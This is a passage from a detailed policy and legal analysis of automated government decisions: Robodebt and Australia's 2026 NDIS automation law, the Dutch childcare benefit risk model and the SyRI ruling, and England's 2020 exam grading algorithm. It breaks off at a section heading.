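Citron had warned of such failures in *Technological Due Process* (2008), and De Liban drew on that article when drafting the federal complaint in Arkansas. Citron argued that policies are written in ordinary language, which a programmer must turn into exact instructions before a computer can apply it. The programmer may have to fill a gap or choose between two readings, and may also make a mistake. The program then applies the result to everyone, so the programmer has in effect made a rule without the public notice and comment that an agency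 would need for the same change.

Citron's main example was a benefits system in Colorado that applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public rulemaking. It ended some breast cancer patients' Medicaid coverage under income and asset limits that no law authorised, and it denied food stamps to people with drug convictions, contrary to state law. Citron doubted that individual appeals would catch such errors, because the systems kept no record of how they reached a result and hearing officers tended to trust the computer. Citron therefore called for audit trails, public code and thorough testing, and advised agencies not to automate decisions that require discretion.

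The Arkansas company's error over diabetes and cerebral palsy fits this account closely, because it changed hundreds of people's care without any official deciding to. The larger choices fit less well because policymakers made them. Officials set the hours for each group, federal officials insisted on an objective tool, and even a perfect programmer would have carried out those decisions. Rulemaking would have let the public object to the table of hours, but it would probably not have exposed the coding errors, which came to light only when someone checked individual cases. Citron's proposals for testing and audit trails would do more to address those errors, but no Arkansas court ordered either.

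The Michigan case supports the argument more strongly. MiDAS treated people's failure to respond by a deadline as fraud, although the legal test was intent. The agency would have struggled to defend this if it had been required to publish it as a proposed rule. Citron's focus on programmers may still understate the responsibility of the agency, which chose to issue the findings without review.

Lawyers in both states had to rely on older law about notice, rulemaking and property, and lawyers in new cases would have to do much the same. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman write in *United States* (2026) that the country still has no national statute that defines automated administrative decisions.

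Arkansas also shows why public rulemaking cannot replace fair treatment in each case. In January 2019 the state switched from RUGs to a different method, this time under rules that a panel of legislators had approved. The new assessment found about 30% of existing participants ineligible for any care, and the state stopped care for some of them before hearing their appeals. Three participants sued, and the state conceded that cutting them off was a mistake. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, the state eventually paid almost $500,000 and agreed to give people better notice of the reasons for any cut.

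## Australia: Robodebt and the 2026 law on automated discretion

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency made much the same mistakes as Michigan's unemployment agency, on a larger scale, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The agency averaged people's annual income across fortnights and sent them a debt notice if they did not correct the result. Seven years after the government conceded that this was unlawful, Parliament expressly allowed computer programs to exercise discretion in the national disability insurance scheme. Most of the argument about that law refers to Robodebt.

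### How averaging created debts

Centrelink, then part of the Department of Human Services, pays benefits every fortnight. Recipients report what they earned in that fortnight, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. The tax office usually knew only what each employer had paid a person over a year. The department had long compared the two records to find people who might have under-reported their earnings, but its staff investigated the mismatches, often by asking employers for payroll records. In 2015 ministers approved a plan to pursue far more mismatches at lower cost, with projected savings of more than A$1 billion.

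The new method divided the annual figure equally among the fortnights the employer said the person had worked, often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that average in each of those fortnights, and treated any difference as a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$1,800 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and lives on benefits with no earnings for the other half. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that a recipient loses 60 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight.

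| | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight | False debt per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$1,800 | A$900 | none, as there was no benefit to repay |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$900 | A$450 |

The A$450 is 60% of the A$750 by which the average exceeds the allowance. Over 13 fortnights it adds up to A$5,850, although this person reported every fortnight truthfully and owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay all year, but many people on benefits have casual work or claim because a job has ended, so the method was least reliable for the people most likely to be assessed by it.

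A mismatch was still a fair reason to ask questions, but the department mishandled cases where it got no answer. It wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure, usually online. Some had to find payslips or bank statements that were five or more years old. If they could not, or never saw the letter, the department used the average, often added a 10% recovery fee, and could send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund. The law required the department to establish a debt before demanding repayment, but in practice the recipient had to disprove it.

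The computer's calculations belong on the first step of the five-step scale. But in the online version that began in 2016, the system could issue a debt notice without an official considering the case, which put it on the fifth step for everyone who did not respond. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

### The warnings officials had

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation, which based each payment on what the person had earned in that fortnight. An early briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, accepted that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 said no change was needed. The Royal Commission later found that Morrison had let cabinet receive misleading information by failing to ask why the position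 had changed, a finding he rejects.

More warnings came in 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients knew nothing about them. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that averaging alone had no legal basis, but the department left the firm's advice in draft.

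All of this advice concerned the method rather than the computers, and a clerk using the same method with a calculator would have broken the same law. Automation mattered because it removed the staff who used to check each mismatch and let the department repeat one legal error hundreds of thousands of times before a court considered it.

### The court cases and the Royal Commission

The Federal Court did not rule against a Robodebt debt until 2019, partly because the department could end a lawsuit by dropping the debt. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued, it recalculated what she owed as zero. Deanna Amato found out about a debt of roughly A$2,750 after the department had taken her tax refund, and her case continued until the government conceded it in November 2019. The court declared that the averaged income figure could not have satisfied a decision-maker that Amato owed the money.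 Because both sides consented to the orders, no judge heard a full defence of the averaging method.

The government stopped raising debts on averages alone and in 2020 promised refunds. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, which included A$112 million in compensation. He wrote in his judgment that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after evidence to the Royal Commission strengthened a claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

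A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, it called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debts. She found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. In a sealed chapter, she referred several people for possible civil or criminal action.

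Most of these findings concern the conduct of ministers and public servants, which a better computer system would have done little to change. But Holmes also recommended that the government consider one consistent legal framework for automation. She said people should know when a computer has made a decision and have a clear way to challenge it, and outside experts should be able to inspect the rules and algorithms behind it.

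### Pintarich: a letter that was not a decision

The Amato orders left open the more basic question of whether a computer's output counts as a decision. The Full Court of the Federal Court had considered that question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. In December 2014 a tax officer entered details into a template system and did not check the letter it produced before it went out. The letter offered a payout figure of A$839,115, "inclusive of" interest, if he paid by the end of January. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest.

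Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to cancel the interest, which the tax office could not simply take back. Two of the three judges disagreed, holding that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had never decided to cancel the interest, so the letter did not record a decision to do so.

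Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with systems that act with little or no human input. He also thought people would be shocked to learn that an agency could disown an official letter because nobody had thought about it. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

The majority's test creates problems for citizens and agencies. A citizen cannot safely rely on a favourable letter, and one who is refused may have no decision to appeal against. An agency whose program sends out thousands of refusals may not have lawfully refused anyone. However, the facts were unusual because an official was handling the case but had not decided the point. The judges therefore did not have to rule on a system that Parliament had authorised to decide by itself.

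Parliament has responded one statute at a time, with provisions that let a computer make certain decisions and treat those decisions as an official's. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) note in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 of these provisions in 2024 and that many contain no safeguards. Social security law already had such a provision during Robodebt, but it could not make averaged income evidence of a debt.

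### What the 2026 disability law allows

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for care, equipment and other support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government introduced that bill in May, mainly to slow the growth in spending, and the budget projected savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. Parliament passed it on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026).

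One part of the new law deals with automation. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's official guide to the bill, sets out its terms. The chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may arrange for a program to take "administrative action", which includes making all or part of a decision. The action may involve an "evaluative determination", which the memorandum defines as any of three things:

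- "a discretion being exercised"
- "an evaluative judgement being made"
- "a state of mind being formed".

The last of these covers the many provisions that require an official to be "satisfied" of something before acting. The law deals with the *Pintarich* problem by treating whatever the program does as the chief executive's own action "for all purposes".

Brennan, Sacher and Santow of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney know of no earlier Australian law that expressly lets a computer program exercise discretion. Germany's general rule, by contrast, allows full automation only where the authority has no discretion.

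### Discretion turned into a decision tree

The rest of the provisions allow something much narrower than the definition, which seems to describe a program that weighs up a person's circumstances. Before a program can make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must issue a standard operating procedure instrument, which lists particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect, and any case that does not fit the list goes to a person.

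For example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that it arrived on time and in the right form. Although satisfaction is a state of mind, anyone can check the date a claim arrived. In another of the department's examples, a program could approve equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and is consistent with the person's plan.

The chief executive exercises the discretion once, for a whole class of cases, and the program applies the result. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing can therefore describe the law as covering discretion while also promising that "truly discretionary or evaluative circumstances" will stay with people. This use of discretion is close to Butler's proposal that British ministers make the main design choices themselves.

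It fits less well with *British Oxygen*, in which Lord Reid let a ministry adopt a firm rule as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say. A program following one of these instruments would refer a case to a human if none of the listed circumstances applied. If one did apply, the program would produce the set outcome, even if the person affected also had an unusual reason for different treatment that was not on the list. This does little harm when the outcome is an approval, but after a refusal the person has to complain or seek a review before anyone considers the reason.

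The limit may also loosen as technology improves, because the chief executive must be satisfied that a program can detect the listed circumstances, and a language model can detect far more in a doctor's letter than older software could. The requirement that circumstances be "sufficiently objective" should rule out many such uses, but the chief executive decides whether it is met.

### Which decisions, and with what safeguards

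The law lists four sections of the NDIS statute under which the chief executive may automate decisions. Three concern claims, payments and price limits. The fourth, section 33, governs what goes into the existing type of participant plan. The department says it listed section 33 so that computer programs could sort supports into standard groups. But the law lists the whole section, and the Parliamentary Library read the original bill as allowing automated approval of these plans.

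The minister can add any other provision of the statute by legislative instrument, which either house of Parliament can reject. If the provision involves discretion, the minister must first be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". The department is already considering adding decisions about whether applicants meet the age and residency rules. It has put off a choice about the new planning system, which starts in April 2027.

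The main safeguards are these:

- Only the chief executive can authorise a use of automation, in writing, and cannot pass that power to anyone else.
- The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the chief executive could lawfully do.
- The chief executive can replace a result that is not "correct or preferable" and backdate the new one to the day of the original.
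- If the law already requires a notice of the decision, the notice must say that a computer program made it.
- The agency must publish which provisions it has automated, and its annual report must describe the kinds of results that turned out to be wrong.
- People keep whatever rights of review they would have had if a person had made the decision.

*Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, describes two more requirements that the House of Representatives added on 1 July. The chief executive must publish a proposed operating procedure at least seven days before making it, and an independent reviewer must examine the amendments in 2029. Seven days' notice is much weaker than American notice-and-comment rulemaking, because the agency does not have to invite comments or answer them.

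Some of the other safeguards are weaker than they look. A decision remains valid even if the chief executive failed to take reasonable steps or the notice did not mention the computer, although a court can overturn it on other grounds. The annual report must cover the kinds of errors but not how many there were, so readers may be unable to work out an error rate.

### The government's case

The department's main argument is that the agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day and already uses computers for many of them, so it wanted clear legal authority for a practice it could not realistically end. The department also cites volume in defending the rule that keeps flawed decisions valid, because doubt about thousands of payments a day could interrupt people's care. It says it listed only provisions for which it understood the whole process, and left out those it had not finished examining.

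This is a good case for automating claims and payments. Checking whether a claim is late or exceeds a price limit takes no judgement, and a provider who entered the wrong price can claim again. But the case does not explain why the minister needs a power to add almost any other decision in the scheme.

### The critics' case

Brennan and colleagues accept that automation can help the NDIS, but say that legislation allowing it "cannot be a blank cheque". They wanted the law to leave discretion with people except where automation would clearly benefit the person affected. They argue that decisions about disability support depend on individual needs, and that a system built on fixed categories will overlook differences between people. UTS (2026), a commentary from the same university, adds that a discretionary decision, unlike a long calculation, has no single right answer for a computer to find.

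That argument is strongest against the minister's power to add provisions, which Brennan and her co-authors say could in theory lead to "total automation of the NDIS". It is less persuasive against the operating procedures, which confine a program to circumstances that the chief executive considers objective. They reply that Parliament can reject the minister's instruments but not an operating procedure, so the limits on discretion depend on a document that the agency writes for itself.

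They also object to giving only the chief executive the power to replace a wrong result. The department sees this as accountability at the highest level. But if programs handled all 660,000 daily claims and got one in a thousand wrong, one office would have 660 errors a day to correct. The chief executive does not have to consider requests, and the staff who deal with participants cannot use the power.

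### Whether these rules would have stopped Robodebt

An operating procedure for Robodebt would have been easy to write because the tax office's annual income figure was objective, a program could divide it by 26, and the same outcome always followed. The law's main test for automating discretion is whether a computer can detect the facts, but Robodebt's flaw was that the facts did not prove a debt.

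The duty to take reasonable steps comes closer. The department suggests these could include getting legal advice on a program's rules, but Robodebt's officials had that advice and went ahead anyway. Publishing the averaging rule in advance would probably have done more, because welfare lawyers would have recognised the problem as soon as they read it, as Carney did when cases reached him.

The clearest response to Robodebt is in another part of the law. The new rules require participants and providers to keep records of what the scheme paid for, and a missing record can turn a payment into a debt. The Ombudsman warned that this could be "a very blunt instrument". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists protections that the Senate added on 18 August. The agency must now tell people that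 they have a debt and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. It must also let people offer other evidence if they lack the required record. Under these rules, a Robodebt recipient would have received reasons and a chance to respond before the agency decided to recover the money, though someone who never saw the letter would still have been at risk.

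### When the program only recommends

The safeguards may not cover the system that worries disability groups most. In September 2025 the government announced that a tool called I-CAN would help set participants' budgets. Staff would interview each participant, and the tool would generate a plan. According to press reports that Brennan and colleagues cite, staff would not be able to change the plan, only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said I-CAN was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would conduct the interviews. Nurses in Arkansas also conducted interviews, but they had no more control over the resulting hours of care than Australian staff would have over the plans.

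Under a note in the new law, a program generally needs no legal authority if it only helps an official to decide, for instance by recommending an outcome. If an official formally approves each plan that I-CAN produces, the agency could argue that the program decided nothing and that the new safeguards do not apply. The department calls a recommendation with a human making the final decision "an appropriate check and balance". Brennan and her co-authors object that the bill does not require staff to have any real power to depart from the recommendation. Georgia van Toorn, an academic quoted by the Parliamentary Library, wants the algorithm, its classification rules and its training data opened to outside scrutiny if the algorithm is to determine who gets support.

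A recent comparison is aged care, where assessors had to accept the funding level that an algorithm produced for each older person. By March 2026 people had requested 834 reviews, though that number is hard to interpret without the total number of assessments. Demand for help from advocates had also risen by half, and the Ombudsman was investigating.

### The missing general law

The government has still not enacted the general framework that the Royal Commission recommended. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024, but Brennan and colleagues found that it had published no report or proposals by the end of May 2026. They argue that without a common standard, each agency builds a system first and asks Parliament for authority afterwards.

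On 7 September 2026, less than three weeks after the NDIS amendments became law, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill as a single standard for the whole federal government. Agencies would have to disclose where they use automated decisions, people would have a right to a quick and genuine review, and officials would have to oversee high-risk decisions and be able to override them.

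Chaney's main example is the aged care algorithm. She says the government let officials override it only after a revolt in the Senate, and then only where the result was "clearly incorrect". An official would apparently still have to accept a figure that they thought was defensible but too low for a particular person. Her bill would need government support to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a large majority.

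## The Netherlands: scoring citizens for fraud risk

Unlike Robodebt, which could send a debt notice without any official considering the case, the Dutch tax authority's risk model only selected childcare benefit applications for officials to check. Thousands of parents still ended up with debts they should never have had. A separate Dutch system, SyRI, searched linked government databases for signs of fraud, and in 2020 a court struck down the law behind it. Different ministries ran the two Dutch systems, though they are often discussed together, and the SyRI ruling did not concern the tax authority's model.

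### A risk score for childcare benefit

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to 96% for some families on low incomes. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and works out the final entitlement later, so parents may have to repay some of the money. From 2011 the office focused more on fraud, especially after a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. It introduced its "risk classification model" in 2013.

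*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains how the model worked. The office trained a statistical model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard of a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, each worth a number of points. Every month the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1. In principle, staff checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically, which put the model on the fifth step of the five-step scale for those cases, while it only classified the rest.

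One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The office's director said that not being Dutch raised the score, but never enough by itself to trigger a check. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers differed by nine points. The model treated people with dual nationality as Dutch, although some press accounts describe dual nationality as a risk factor.

Nationality can affect entitlement because foreigners must be living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The regulator concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information, and that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. The office had already dropped it in October 2018, but only because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

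The official who received a high-scoring file could not see which indicators had produced the score, and so could not have explained why the computer had picked that family. The official usually asked the parent for documents. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that selection immediately suspended a parent's benefit. But according to the benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), only new applicants had to wait for their money, while parents who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount until the check was over.

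### How a small error led to full repayment

The consequences of the check depended on the law and on how officials read it. Until late 2019 the office applied the rules so strictly that a parent who failed one condition could lose the whole benefit. Amnesty International gives the examples of a missing signature on a childcare contract and a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share of the cost.

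If a nursery charged €12,000 for a year, the state might advance 96% of it, or €11,520, and the parent owed the other €480. If the parent paid only €380, the office could demand the entire €11,520 back over the missing €100. Families on the lowest incomes received the largest subsidies, so they often had the most to repay. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

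Another rule made the debts harder to pay off. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the office automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred the parent from paying in instalments. The office used this threshold to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster, and did not check what the parent had intended. Michigan's agency had made a similar mistake when it treated a missed deadline as proof of fraud.

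The office also had a financial reason to be harsh, because it had to recover enough money to pay for its new anti-fraud methods. Its staff searched for fraud without the model, too. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

### How much of the harm came from the model

Between 2013 and 2019 the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of these cases. This rate doesn't show that the model was accurate, because under the strict reading even a trivial mistake could count as an error. The office probably also trained the model on such cases, since it used applications it considered incorrect as training data.

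Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, only about 5,500 are recognised victims of the scandal. There are tens of thousands of recognised victims in all, so most of these victims must have come to the office's attention in some other way.

The benefits office's study also compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 that staff had checked because the benefit was large. Officials treated the two groups much alike. The researchers had picked 100 files in each group because they belonged to victims. Of the remaining 500 in each group, 146 in the model group and 145 in the other involved recognised victims.

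Officials also often failed to give parents in both groups a legal protection. They were supposed to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for lack of information, but when a parent had not replied fully, they sent one in only 71 of 221 cases in the model group and 14 of 197 in the other. Officials marked people in the model group for a manual check of every later change more often than people in the other group (233 cases out of 600, compared with 186), which does count against the model.

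The office was studying its own conduct, although two outside professors reviewed the design and results. It did not assess whether the decisions were right. The comparison also cannot show that the model did not discriminate, because it began after the model had selected people to check. An analysis in 2022 had found that another indicator, based on age and citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

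The study suggests that the law and the officials' habits caused most of the harm once a check began. Without the model, the office would probably have harmed different families, but not far fewer. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 found that the office had confused the risk of an error, which the model was built to predict, with the risk of fraud.

### Resignation, fines and compensation

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. According to DutchNews (2022), the regulator later imposed a fine of €2.75 million for the benefits office's use of nationality data and another of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters that covered taxes as well as benefits. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) adds that managers had told staff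 to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk, so officials could evidently discriminate without a model.

The number of families affected is still in dispute. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, and the government had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) attributes the figure to seven people closely involved in the assessments. The ministry will not ask for the money back. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims.

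The ministry had finished nearly all of its full assessments by early 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), but many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. Four in five choose to claim through a foundation called SGH, which was settling about 300 claims a month in September. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that SGH needs to settle at least 675 a month for the government to make everyone entitled an offer by the end of 2027. The bill may also grow, because a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. The ruling was published on 25 November, and three members of parliament questioned the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin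 and Mathlouti, 2026).

### SyRI: searching linked databases

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* or "system risk indication", belonged to the Ministry of Social Affairs. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other public bodies could ask the minister to search their combined records for signs of fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes the process:

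1. The public bodies supplied data from up to 17 categories, including taxes, debts, housing, education, pensions and health insurance.
2. A data agency replaced names and addresses with codes, linked the files and ran them through a risk model. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, with more points for rarer indicators. A total at or above a fixed cut-off was a potential hit.
3. The agency restored the names behind the hits, and analysts at the ministry's inspectorate decided which ones deserved investigation.
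4. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of those people to the public bodies that had asked for the search.

A risk report could not be the only basis for a penalty. But it could stay in a register for two years, police and prosecutors could request it, and the state did not have to tell the person it described that it existed.

The government gave only a few examples of indicators. One was that two claimants lived together but had registered at different addresses. Another was that someone had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and had registered several vehicles in a short time. By the time of the court case, the state had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem districts.

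Parliament gave SyRI a specific legal basis in 2014, after nearly a decade of pilot projects without one. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the legislation passed without meaningful debate, and several legislators later had trouble remembering their part in it.

### Why the court could not judge proportionality

Civil rights groups, two authors and a trade union challenged the law itself, so they did not need to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if the law allows it, the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim, and the intrusion is proportionate to the benefit it brings.

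The court accepted much of the state's case. It agreed that benefit fraud was a serious problem and that the government should use new technology against it. It also rejected the argument that the state had to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

The state lost because it would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI only compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree". The claimants said it used deep learning, in which a program finds complex patterns for itself. The judges accepted ministers' statements that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but said they could not verify the state's description. They added that the law would allow deep learning in future.

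To weigh the intrusion against the benefit, the court needed to know which facts put a person under suspicion, whether anyone had shown that those facts indicated fraud, and whether using them singled out poor people or immigrants. The law did not provide this information. The analysts' review did not solve the problem, because their method was also secret. Without this information or some compensating safeguard, the court could not conclude that the interference was always proportionate.

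The judges also objected to the amount of data, saying it was "hard to imagine" personal data that SyRI could not use. Each public body decided whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the whole search beforehand. The court therefore declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect.

The American judges in *Synar* accepted that no court could review the deficit forecasts. The judges in The Hague had more reason to insist on review, because SyRI examined individuals' private lives.

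The judges did not ban risk scoring or find that SyRI had discriminated or made mistakes. Their ruling also does not rule out keeping a model secret from the public, provided the law contains other safeguards. Giving an independent inspector full access might be enough, and would also address the state's worry that disclosing the model would help fraudsters. The judges did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under EU data protection law, but the EU's highest court has since ruled that a score can itself be one.

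### A public register and more biased scores

The government did not appeal. In December 2022 it opened a public register in which agencies describe the algorithms they use. Amnesty International had called for such a register the year before. Registration was voluntary at first. People can learn from a register that a system exists, which many of those scored by the childcare model or SyRI did not know. But it does less to solve the problem the Hague court faced, because an agency can describe a model's purpose and data without publishing its indicators, their weights or its error rate.

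The benefits office shut down the childcare model for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. According to the office's study, it has since deleted old markings for manual checks and tightened the rules for adding new ones. It also no longer stops a benefit on the day it sends the reminder. But the office says it receives too many applications to check them all by hand and still needs a way to select some. In December 2024 it was testing a new model for rent benefit while completing an assessment of the effects on human rights.

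Investigators have found biased scoring elsewhere in the Netherlands. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the machine learning model that Rotterdam had used to score welfare recipients, and their experiments showed that it systematically gave vulnerable groups higher risk scores. In 2024 the government apologised for a risk profile used by DUO, the agency that pays student grants, to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile selected students with a migration background more often, although it scored students only on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. Since this bias arose without the use of nationality, removing nationality from the childcare model would not necessarily have made that model's selections fair.

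## England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020, the government cancelled school exams in England because of COVID-19, but it still wanted national results to be similar to those of previous years. That summer, a statistical model gave teenagers grades that depended heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done. The national results came close to the government's target, but Ofqual, the exams regulator, abandoned the model four days after the first results came out.

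Most of the dispute concerned A-levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and which decide many university places. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. The same plan covered GCSEs, which pupils take at 16.

### A national target

Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, announced on 18 March that exams were cancelled. On 31 March he directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

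This made it hard for Ofqual to let teachers award the grades. Ofqual had asked schools for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved. According to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual's technical report on the model, those grades would have raised the share of A-levels at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Between 2018 and 2019 that share had changed by about one percentage point. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally pictured each pupil on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have been unfair to pupils at the stricter ones even without a national target.

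Ofqual also considered deliberately grading generously. It recognised that a grade that was too low would harm a pupil far more than one that was too high. But it decided to keep overall results broadly in line with earlier years, citing Williamson's direction and the risk of devaluing other years' grades. It allowed some leniency in the details.

It therefore used teachers mainly to rank each school's pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. Earlier research had found that only about half of teachers' predicted grades were right, with a third too high and a sixth too low, but that teachers were good at judging which pupils would do better than others. The model combined these rankings with the school's past results in the subject, three years' worth for A-levels, and with its pupils' earlier exam results.

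### From a school's past to a pupil's grade

Ofqual compared 11 models and chose one called Direct Centre Performance ("centre" means a school or college). For every grade in every subject, the model predicted the share of a school's pupils who would get that grade or better:

P = C + r(q − p)

- C is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade or better.
- q is the share of this year's pupils who would be expected to get it, judging by how pupils across the country with similar earlier results had done.
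- p is the same expected share for the school's past pupils.
- r is the fraction of pupils whose earlier results are on record. Ofqual used this year's fraction or the past one, whichever was lower.

The bracket therefore adjusts the school's past results up if this year's pupils look stronger than those before them, and down if they look weaker. Suppose 20% of a school's history pupils got an A or better in past years. The expected share is 25% for this year's pupils and 22% for the past ones, and r is 0.8. Then P is 20% + 0.8 × (25% − 22%), or 22.4%.

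Exam boards turned this share into grades by working down the teachers' ranking. A pupil got the grade if their rank minus 0.5, divided by the size of the class, was no more than P. In a class of ten, the top three pupils are at 5%, 15% and 25%, so only the first two get an A. The boards then moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's results close to those predicted, which could change the grades of pupils near a boundary.

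No examiner looked at any pupil's work. Teachers supplied the rankings, but the calculated grade was the official one, so the model is on the fifth step of the five-step scale.

### Why an excellent pupil could miss the top grade

The model used earlier exam results only to compare groups, so an exceptional pupil's own results mattered only through their effect on the figures for the whole class. For example, a school might never have had an A* in a subject, and its pupils' GCSE results might usually be just above the national median. One year, its class of 20 might include a pupil in the top tenth nationally.

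In the example subject in Ofqual's report, 36.1% of pupils in that top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5% of those just above the middle. In a class of 20, the exceptional pupil raises the predicted share of A*s by 35.6 ÷ 20, or about 1.8 percentage points. But the top-ranked pupil needs a predicted share of at least 0.5 ÷ 20, or 2.5%, for an A*, so the pupil gets an A at best unless the boards lower the national boundary far enough. A larger class makes no difference because it shrinks both numbers by the same proportion.

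It was reasonable to predict that this pupil would not get an A*, since nearly two-thirds of such pupils would not have got one. But the pupil would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of an A* by sitting the exam, and had no chance of one under the formula.

The same thing happened at the bottom of the ranking. In Ofqual's worked example of a school with 35 candidates, the model predicted that 96.9% would pass. The last pupil was 98.6% of the way down the ranking and so failed, whatever grade the teacher had proposed. Nationally, teachers had expected 0.3% of A-level entries to fail. The model raised this to 1.8%, adding about 11,000 fails, but the rate was still lower than the 2.5% recorded in 2019.

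The grading algorithm also did not account for schools' recent improvement. Ofqual had found that only 0.8% of schools improved their GCSE results by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. Assuming no trend was therefore the safer prediction for most schools, but it disadvantaged the few whose improvement would have continued.

### Small classes kept their teachers' grades

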